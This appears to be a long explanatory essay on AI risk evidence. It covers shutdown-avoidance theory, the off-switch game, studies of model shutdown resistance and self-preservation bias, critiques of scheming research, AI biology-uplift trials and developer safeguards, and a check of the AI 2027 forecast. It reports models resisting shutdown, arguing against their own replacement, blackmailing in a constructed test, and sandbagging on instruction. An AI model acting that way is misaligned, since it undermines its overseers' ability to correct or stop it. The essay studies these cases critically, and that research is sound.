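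Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot delivers the coffee 90 per cent of the time if nobody interrupts it, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. Disabling the switch takes time, which lowers its chance from 90 to 85 per cent, but this is still above 81, so the robot disables it. If the chance of a shutdown were only 2 per cent, leaving the switch alone would give about 88 per cent, and the robot would do that instead. The robot therefore has the strongest incentive to disable the switch when people are most likely to use it.

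The argument about the coffee-fetching robot also applies to one that makes paper clips or calculates digits of pi, because it too would do less of its job after a shutdown. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence, meaning that systems with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Russell illustrates this with a self-driving car, which will not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because engineers make it a better driver.

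The easiest premise to doubt is that the system always takes the best action for a single goal, because few real systems do. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro claimed that learning and self-improvement would lead almost every sufficiently powerful system to work in much the same way. If he is wrong, the argument still applies to systems that plan well, but it is weaker as a claim about AI in general.

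### Whether anyone has to build in the drive

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who directed AI research at Facebook, often objected that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless engineers gave them one. Pinker similarly wrote that stories of AI taking over the world project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence and assume that clever robots would want to depose their masters.

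Russell replies that a machine will avoid being shut down even if engineers don't give it a desire to survive, because staying on helps it reach whatever objective they do give it. This answers LeCun's point about instincts, since the coffee robot has none. But Russell goes too far when he says that self-preservation will follow from any objective. A chess program searches for the best way to reach its objective, yet it does not protect its power supply, because it represents only the board and the pieces. A program that answers one question and stops has almost nothing to gain from staying on. The argument applies only to a system that works on a task for some time, can predict how a shutdown would affect the task, and can act to prevent the shutdown.

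The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised a different objection, that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society for the sake of a goal without understanding the trouble it was causing people. Russell answers that the program might understand this and still carry on, because nobody had made people's troubles part of its objective. Language models can describe in detail what people would object to, but evaluators still have to find out whether that knowledge affects what the models do.

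Pinker also expected the "culture of safety" in advanced societies to deal with any serious risk from AI. Russell points out that such a culture consists of people who identify possible failures and find ways to prevent them. Some of his colleagues at Berkeley were already doing this for the off switch.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues including Dragan and Russell, turned the argument into a small mathematical model. In the model, a robot is considering an action that may help or harm a person. It aims to benefit the person but is unsure whether the action would. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

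Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. A shutdown is worth 0.

| What the robot does | Average result if the action is good | Average result if the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for a person who always judges correctly | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Waits for a person who errs 40 per cent of the time | +6 | −4 | 2 |

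Waiting for a reliable person is worth 6 points on average, because the robot gets the benefit if the action is good and avoids the harm if it is bad. Disabling the switch would give up 4 of those points, so the robot has a reason to leave it working even though it thinks the action is probably good.

This advantage disappears if the person errs 40 per cent of the time. The person then blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, and the robot does equally well by acting alone. With these payoffs, and as long as the robot thinks the action is more likely to be good than bad,

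advantage of waiting = 10 × (chance the action is bad − chance the person errs)

The robot gains by waiting only if the person is wrong less often than the robot's own best guess. A robot that is 99 per cent sure of its plan would wait only for someone who is wrong less than once in a hundred decisions, and one that is completely certain would wait only for someone who is never wrong.

The flat error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake. In one version of their formula, a person would choose wrongly about 45 per cent of the time when an action was worth 1 point either way, but only 12 per cent of the time when it was worth 10. Distracted operators, such as the one in Uber's test car, may be less reliable than this when the stakes are high.

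Some people should not be able to switch an AI system off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an automated car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off button, because it is clear where the car should go and the child is a poor judge of its driving.

"The Off-Switch Game" recommends that designers build systems that are uncertain about their objectives and treat a person's decision to switch them off as evidence that their plan was bad. This uncertainty gives a robot a positive reason to keep its switch. Earlier work by Soares and colleagues tried to adjust a robot's goal so that it would accept a shutdown, but at best they made the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

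A robot that is much less certain about what people want than the evidence warrants will keep asking about plans that are plainly good, or fail to find a plan worth proposing. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. They therefore advised designers to represent uncertainty accurately rather than add as much as possible.

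Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave this advice nine years before the shutdown tests of 2025. Their model let people calculate when a machine would have a reason to accept correction, although Ng had doubted that anyone could work productively on such problems so early.

### Why the game does not describe a language model

The game depends on assumptions that language models do not clearly meet:

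- The robot calculates the expected value of each option and picks the highest. Developers train a language model to predict text and then adjust it with rewards, and nobody can read from the result how much it values each outcome.
- The designers have succeeded in making the person's benefit the robot's goal. Reward hacking shows that a training objective can differ from what its designers wanted.
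- The robot has a sensible estimate of how likely its plan is to be bad and how often the person errs.
- The person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. If there were another source, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.
- The robot chooses once. An AI agent may take thousands of steps, and an early one could affect whether anyone can intervene later.

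*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes some of the mathematical restrictions. It calculates what the robot should do for any pattern of beliefs and human error, and calls the original assumptions about both "typically not realistic". But its robot is still a calculating agent with a goal that its designers chose. An engineer cannot learn from the results how to give a language model the right kind of uncertainty, or whether the model would use it as the theory requires.

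### What the 2025 tests can show

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models, reports that several of them sometimes avoided shutdown in constructed settings. People have used such results to support three claims:

- Shutdown avoidance can occur in existing models.
- It is common when people use these models for ordinary work.
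- It comes from a stable goal that a model carries from one task to the next.

The trials support the claim that AI systems can resist being switched off. They do not show how common this is in ordinary work, because researchers designed the trials to create a conflict between finishing a task and allowing a shutdown.

Researchers at Google DeepMind investigated the cause in 2025. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a task and told it to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing. It complied immediately in 84 per cent of 1,000 runs. The researchers suspected that the model had no clear way to rank the two conflicting instructions, so they added an instruction that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else. The model then complied in all 1,000 runs.

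The researchers also told the model that it would be wiped and replaced with a newer one, which ought to trigger a survival drive if it has one. With the clear instructions, it still complied every time. So did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. All three models also complied every time when the shutdown came after they had finished the task. The researchers concluded that the setting provided little evidence of a drive to survive. They considered accidents from unclear instructions a greater danger than models pursuing their own goals.

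These results do not rule out rare failures, since no failures in 1,000 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. That limit applies only to the setting and wording tested. Other testers had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced shutdown avoidance but did not eliminate it. The Google DeepMind researchers tried those instructions in their own setting and found them less effective than the ones they had written. An ordinary operator is unlikely to test several wordings thousands of times before relying on one.

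All these results are consistent with Omohundro's argument. They are evidence against an instinct for survival, but the argument does not require one. A system that avoids shutdown only to finish a task should stop avoiding it once the task is done, and the models did. The argument also allows that designers can counteract the tendency to avoid shutdown, and a clear instruction is a simple way to do that.

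The theory that AI systems tend to resist being switched off is hard to test. If avoidance confirms it and compliance only shows that someone counteracted the tendency, no result could count against it. A fairer test would first establish that capable agents could predict how shutdown would affect an unfinished task, then give them the task with no instruction about shutdown. If they made no attempt to avoid shutdown, the theory would have failed for those agents.

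People also disagree about how much a stable goal matters. Those who think it matters a lot can argue that developers who control the goal in each session can also add a rule that shutdown comes first. Those who think it matters less can answer that almost every long task gives an agent the same reason to stay on, so it could behave the same way each time without carrying a goal over. The two sides differ mainly over whether such a rule will keep working as agents get better at long tasks.

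### Lessons from the search for ape language

The most thorough criticism of this kind of research is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. The paper examines studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. It compares these studies, which include tests of shutdown avoidance, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

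A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she saw a swan she signed "water bird". Many researchers took this as evidence that apes could combine words to make new meanings. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's answers, and that Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repeated request for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after he published his results.

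Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming relies too heavily on anecdotes. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit and lied to him so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. As far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the main articles claiming evidence of scheming had yet passed peer review.

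They also found that many studies lacked a suitable control condition. In one study, researchers told models to answer certain dangerous questions wrongly, and the models did so. The researchers warned governments that models might hide their abilities, but the result could equally show that models follow instructions. Perfect behaviour is also not a fair standard of comparison, because models vary in their answers and make ordinary mistakes.

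Their third criticism is that researchers have no clear theory of what would count as scheming. Suppose someone tells a model to recommend dessert A but also tells it that dessert B is better, and the model wavers between them. Summerfield and colleagues argue that many results in which a model wavers between finishing its work and shutting down have the same form, though nobody would call the dessert result a threat to humanity. The Google DeepMind experiments support their view of the likely cause. But the consequences differ, because a system that sometimes refuses to stop can do harm even if it is only confused.

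The fourth criticism is of language that attributes beliefs and desires to models. One study of how models behave when told about their own training used "pretending" and related words 137 times. Summerfield and colleagues object that a language model can take on many roles, and that it is unclear what pretending means for a system without one identity of its own. They compare the model to an actor playing a gangster, from whose performance an audience learns little about how the actor behaves at home. Yet they praise the same study's controls, because comparing two closely matched conditions made it possible to identify which part of the instructions changed the model's behaviour.

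*Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, extends the criticism to technical methods. It cites work in which similar ways of detecting deception led to inconsistent conclusions about the same kind of behaviour.

### Replies to the criticism

One objection that Summerfield and colleagues expected from safety researchers is that a single case is enough to show that a dangerous behaviour is possible. They reply that when a tennis player wrongly calls a ball out, spectators need to see whether it happens again before they can tell cheating from a mistake. This is a good reply to the TaskRabbit story, but not to the full set of shutdown trials. Summerfield and colleagues cited a social media post for that work, but *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* has since reported repeated trials with many models and varied instructions,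 so the evidence is no longer anecdotal.

Another objection is that AI develops so quickly that careful studies will arrive too late. Summerfield and colleagues partly agree, and accept that researchers should sometimes publish preliminary results. The slow trial of AI Consult illustrates the problem. But a quick experiment can still include a control, as the Google DeepMind researchers showed in what they called a brief investigation.

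Some people would also accept weaker evidence of scheming because the consequences could be catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues reply that researchers should judge evidence by the same standard whatever the stakes, or they will confirm what they already fear. This is right about the evidence, but a government can still decide to act on weak evidence when the possible loss is large. It should say that the evidence is weak and that it is acting because of the stakes.

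### Asking the same question from both sides

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) designed a test with the kind of controls Summerfield and colleagues wanted. They asked 23 models whether a company should replace an AI system with one that had better average scores. Each model answered twice using the same figures, once as the installed system and once as its proposed replacement.

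A model that advises against replacement in both roles may simply be cautious, and one that advises replacement both times may care most about the scores. Migliarini and colleagues counted the cases in which a model advised keeping the old system when it played that system, but advised replacing it when it played the new one:

self-preservation rate = scenarios with this reversal ÷ all scenarios

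Migliarini and colleagues used 1,000 scenarios. Thirteen of the 23 models had reversal rates above 40 per cent. The highest rate was 77.7 per cent, for a version of Grok 4, and the lowest was 3.5 per cent, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that answered at random would make this reversal 25 per cent of the time and the opposite reversal equally often. They found the opposite reversal extremely rare, so chance does not explain the high rates.

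They also had models judge the two systems from an outsider's position. The advice models gave as outsiders usually matched what they said in the role of the replacement. For the models with the highest rates, it matched what they said in the role of the installed system much less often. This suggests that the installed role was the main cause of the inconsistency.

Even so, the test cannot separate self-preservation from ordinary role-play. A model may reverse its position because its role has changed, as a lawyer does when representing a landlord instead of a tenant, without having any stake in the outcome. A useful further control would be to have the model speak for another product that a company planned to replace, such as an old printer. If the model defended the printer just as strongly, the result would reflect advocacy rather than self-preservation. The test also measured only recommendations,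 and a model that argues against its replacement might still do nothing to prevent it.

Some of the results fit poorly with a simple version of Omohundro's theory, in which better planners would protect themselves more. Qwen3-30B scored 76.6 per cent in its ordinary version and 33.2 per cent in a version trained to reason at length before answering. But the difference may be partly because models sometimes recognised the test. When Migliarini and colleagues told the models that it was an evaluation, the reasoning version's score fell to 19.7 per cent, while the ordinary version's hardly changed.

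A low rate is not always a good sign either. In another test, which used real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any competitor, including some with lower scores. Its consistency may have come more from deference than from good judgement, and a company that followed its advice could end up with a worse system.

Migliarini and colleagues answer the criticisms about anecdotes and controls better than the one about language. They define self-preservation without implying consciousness and say that their measure does not reveal motives, but they also describe models as fabricating excuses and showing "tribalism". *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) studies a small model's choices between continuing and stopping, and its language is more careful. It says that a choice to continue does not demonstrate a "self-preservation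 objective, motive, or intention".

### From constructed tests to ordinary use

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is the widest review of the evidence so far. It covers 19 studies of eight properties that could help a system escape human control, including self-preservation. Three of the reviewers independently rated whether each study measured the right thing, covered enough of it, and produced results that would hold outside the experiment. They judged self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability.

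None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold in ordinary use. Uuk and colleagues chose the studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results, and still found the evidence weak. But they covered only systems available up to mid-2025. They also warn that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous behaviour realistically, because a responsible experimenter would not give a system a real chance to escape control. Realistic proof could therefore be impossible to get until after an accident.

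There is so far no good evidence that AI systems in use often avoid shutdown. In a test constructed by Anthropic, a model resorted to blackmail, but *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that Anthropic has not seen this harmful behaviour in practice. The agents in the Hugging Face breach were apparently trying to get a better score, not to survive. To measure how often agents avoid shutdown, developers would have to record every attempt to stop an agent, whether the agent stopped, and whether it had an unfinished task.

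The claim about a stable goal has even less support. Conflicting instructions explain much of the behaviour in the setting that Google DeepMind studied, and role-play could explain the reversals that Migliarini and colleagues found. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* similarly concludes that the behaviour can be a side effect of pursuing a task. Researchers could test for a stable goal by checking whether the same model protects itself across unrelated tasks, in different roles and when it has no task left to finish.

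Operators can make shutdown more reliable without waiting for that research. They can tell an agent that a shutdown takes priority over its task, keep the switch on a machine the agent cannot alter, and practise using the switch while the agent is partway through a job.

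## Biological weapons: safeguards adopted before the trial results

In 2025 AI companies restricted what their strongest models would tell users about biology, as a precaution against biological weapons. No large trial had yet tested whether a model could help an untrained person in a laboratory. Operators can likewise practise switching off an agent without knowing whether it would ever resist, though that precaution is less burdensome.

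The scenario is that someone without training uses an AI system to do laboratory work that would otherwise be beyond them, and that this work leads to a biological weapon. Such a person would need:

- knowledge of what to do, and of how to correct an experiment that fails;
- the hands-on skill to do it;
- materials, equipment and somewhere to work;
- the intent to cause harm.

Few people have all four. The researcher David Manheim says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that "most people don't want to do terrorism", and those who do rarely have the expertise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI could give that expertise to many malicious but otherwise average people.

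Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. The possible uplift depends on how hard each step is without AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the people who tried could find and understand the instructions on the internet, and that one in twenty of those could carry them out. Perfect help with the instructions would at most double the number who succeed, while perfect help with the laboratory work could multiply it by twenty. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, points out that published instructions for most of the relevant techniques have existed for decades, so it matters a great deal whether a test measures knowledge or skill.

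| What the person needs | Question-based tests | Developers' planning tests | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hands-on skill | No | No | Yes, on safe substitutes |
| Materials and equipment | No | On paper only | No, the organisers supply them |
| Intent | No | No | No |

Evidence about intent has to come from elsewhere. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). That does not establish what the scientists intended, and it provides little evidence about novices because the users were scientists.

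### What the virology test measures

The best-known question-based test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio introduced in 2025. It has 322 questions about what to do when a virology experiment goes wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, published in May 2026, reports that leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of the test. The latest models, working alone, scored between 55 and 61 per cent.

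The experts knew more than their score suggests. A question presents several statements, and anyone who misjudges one of them gets no credit for the question. If a question has six statements, and a person's errors are independent of one another,

score = (share of statements judged correctly)^6

A score of 22 per cent then corresponds to judging about 78 per cent of statements correctly, and a score of 58 per cent to about 91 per cent. The models are still well ahead, but the gap is smaller than in the headline scores.

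To find out whether novices could use this knowledge, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 of them biology problems to solve at a computer. Some could consult several AI models, and the others had only the internet. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

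The novices often did worse with AI than the models did alone. On the virology test they averaged 28 per cent, about half the score of the latest models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people were not using the models as effectively as they could. An attacker in the scenario would have the same difficulty, at least until they had practised or the models had become easier to use.

The virology test may have good construct validity as a measure of knowledge, but it was never meant to measure whether someone could make a weapon. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer model's results on the test, says the test measures relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

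### What developers found in their own tests

Developers can test a model before release and with its safeguards switched off. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic compared how well people planned the acquisition of a biological weapon with and without AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the uplift as 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. It also lists a 2025 Anthropic laboratory study that found no evidence of uplift but had only eight participants.

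Anthropic later found that its Opus and Mythos models helped biologists with doctorates write better protocols for complex virology experiments, and write them much faster. But according to the Hindustan Times, each of those protocols contained a critical error that would have made the experiment fail. The models also tended to encourage experts who proposed unworkable ideas. A novice would be less likely than these biologists to notice either problem.

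### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of hands-on skill so far, a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

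The participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The organisers told them what to achieve, but participants had to find their own instructions and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Three of the five tasks formed the "core sequence", which models the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial cannot replicate by itself, which made it safer to study. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the completion rates for each task:

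| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The trial's main measure was completion of all three core tasks. Four people with AI managed it, and five without.

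AI seemed to help more with partial progress. Participants who had it finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. But participants who used AI more were no better at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A video can show what a healthy culture looks like, which is hard to learn from a chatbot's description.

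### What nine successes can show

The trial had nine successes in total, so one or two people could have changed the result. The AI group would have been ahead if one more participant with AI had finished and one fewer without it.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish. Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) expected 12 and 27 per cent for the two groups. Both forecasts were much too high for the AI group, where four successes out of 77 are consistent with a true rate of about 2 to 13 per cent.

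The forecasters may still have been right about the relative benefit. They expected AI to make success a little more than twice as likely. The observed ratio was 0.79, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of a participant's odds of finishing.

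Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more precise estimate. The estimated uplift on a typical task was about 1.4 times, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability under the model that AI helped at all was 85.5 per cent. This estimate draws on many more successes, but they came mostly from the easier tasks, and the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people finished.

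The trial therefore cannot show whether AI doubled novices' success, but a much larger effect is unlikely, at least for these people and models. That is useful because the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would expect a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

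The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do, which made it easier than a real attempt. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate tasks instead of one continuous project. But an attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, practise at home and ask other people for help, all of which the rules prohibited.

By the time Active Site published the results in February 2026, companies had released four new frontier models with better biological abilities. Trials of 2026 models are still scarce. The developers of Beam ran one with 20 people, but it involved no laboratory work and found no significant difference. Active Site scheduled a follow-up to its own trial for later in 2026.

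### Poor advice or unskilled hands

How far the results apply to newer models depends on why the novices failed. Better models could help a lot if the advice was wrong, but better advice would help only a little if the novices lacked practice.

Olvera argues that biologists learn through practice, by failing repeatedly under the supervision of someone experienced. She writes that even moving liquid from one container to another can take a student more than fifty attempts. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that this view fails to distinguish between skills of very different difficulty. They think a novice can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, but diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience.

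The trial partly supports both views. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. But fewer than one in five people in either group assembled the DNA or produced the virus.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked more closely at the DNA task, using participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to combine, a step they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many of them also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 used both the right pieces and a suitable method, and 12 of them succeeded.

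That raises the apparent success rate of the hands-on part from 12 in 56 (21 per cent) to 12 in 29 (41 per cent). The higher figure may be too high, since people who chose correctly were probably more capable in other ways too, but it suggests that bad advice caused a good share of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They therefore expect that future trials could find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but only another laboratory trial can test it.

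People with basic university training in biology may also be more important to watch than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that they could gain more from AI because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The trial cannot show whether they do, because Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

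### Acting before the results

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before any of this evidence was available. It used a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. A model would cross this threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain biological and similar weapons, and it would then need protections that the company calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

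Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two sets of measures. One makes a model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm, for example by using programs called classifiers to screen conversations for dangerous requests. The other protects the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to run the model without those safeguards. Anthropic started work on both when its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require them.

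Anthropic then released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections and Sonnet 4 without them. It had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but said it could no longer rule this out. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes the company's statement calling the step "precautionary and provisional".

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI applied its safeguards for "High" biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Google also strengthened its precautions that year.

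If Anthropic had waited for the laboratory trial, it would have sold Opus 4 without these protections for nine months, and the results would still have been inconclusive. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), also argues against waiting for such trials. The study took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, while a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Classifiers also take months to build, so developers who start only after a trial reveals danger will be late.

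Early safeguards also give developers practice. Filters that block dangerous questions also block legitimate ones, and engineers need to see them in use to learn where to relax them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's widely available Claude Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model. But it blocked about 40 per cent fewer biology requests than the previous version, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Researchers can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which has looser restrictions.

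The argument for early safeguards is strongest when a mistake would be hard to undo. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the filters if a trial produces worrying results, but it cannot take back weights it has already published for anyone to download.

### How far "cannot rule out" should go

One objection to these decisions is that a developer can always say it "cannot rule out" uplift. Even if all 77 participants with AI had failed, their true success rate could still have been as high as about 4 per cent. A developer that keeps restrictions until it has ruled out all uplift will keep them for ever, and they will block scientists' questions and slow their research.

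Developers could meet this objection by naming the smallest uplift that would justify the restrictions, then running a trial large enough to detect it. Suppose they chose a doubling of the internet group's completion rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this increase. That is roughly four times the size of Active Site's trial. It would be expensive but feasible for these developers, though it would still cover only novices and one generation of models.

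The other objection is that developers are judging themselves. Anthropic now uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones that could do far more damage. For CB-1, the company no longer relies on showing that its strongest models lack the ability, and relies on its safeguards instead. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2. It also wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

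Those two statements are compatible if the uplift falls short of what a novel weapon would require, and the critical errors in the biologists' protocols give some reason to think it does. But an outsider cannot easily check at what point "significant" help reaches the threshold. Anthropic can also move the threshold. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, complains that the company has also abandoned its commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot give enough assurance about risk.

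A company may also fail to apply the safeguards it has promised. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that its biological classifiers had been off for some contractors' conversations with its models over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company downgraded the verdict it had given in February. It deserves credit for publishing the fault, but the public learned of it only because Anthropic chose to investigate and disclose what it found.

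Governments have started to build the means to check such judgements, some of them before any harm has occurred, so lawmakers face the evidence dilemma too. In late 2026 the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, it will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies could supply two thirds of the money, so the lab's independence will depend on who chooses its tests and whether it can publish results that its funders dislike.

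## "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology": a scenario checked against events

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their models' help with biology because of what they thought those models might be able to do. Outsiders can judge such expectations more easily when forecasters commit to dates and figures. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) gives both for AI as a whole. In its scenario, AI systems take over AI research and overtake people at every task by the end of 2027.

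Two weeks later Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published a very different account, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that AI would transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people could stay in control of it by fairly ordinary means. By late 2026 there was enough evidence to check parts of both accounts.

### A forecast written as a story

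Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had made an earlier forecast in 2021, describing what he expected from AI over the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that he got most of it right. Some things came sooner than he expected. For example, he had predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. The rise in AI-written propaganda that he predicted did not happen.

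For "AI 2027", he and four co-authors wrote the first few months, then kept asking what would follow until they reached the end. They then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote two endings, one in which the race to build more powerful AI continues and a more hopeful one in which it slows down.

In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains AI agents to speed up its own research. By early 2026 it improves its methods 50 per cent faster than it could without them. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this a progress multiplier of 1.5, because a week's work with AI achieves what would otherwise take a week and a half. The multiplier applies only to better methods, which they take to be about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, so in simplified form

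overall speed of progress = 0.5 + 0.5 × multiplier

A multiplier of 1.5 makes AI progress only 25 per cent faster overall. In the scenario, the multiplier is 3 by January 2027, which doubles the speed of progress, and better systems then raise it further. Kokotajlo and colleagues did not expect the acceleration to go on for ever. If ordinary research would exhaust the easy discoveries in five to ten years, AI working 100 times as fast would exhaust them in 18 to 37 days.

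"AI 2027" places AGI in 2027, which its authors considered the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. They also thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times faster or slower than in the story.

### Turning events into a percentage

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo co-wrote the scenario and now work with their co-writers as the AI Futures Project. This table gives some of their results.

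| Prediction for 2025 | What Lifland and Kokotajlo found |
|---|---|
| The best model scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI was worth this much in October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |
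| AI agents that use computers struggle to win widespread use | Correct |
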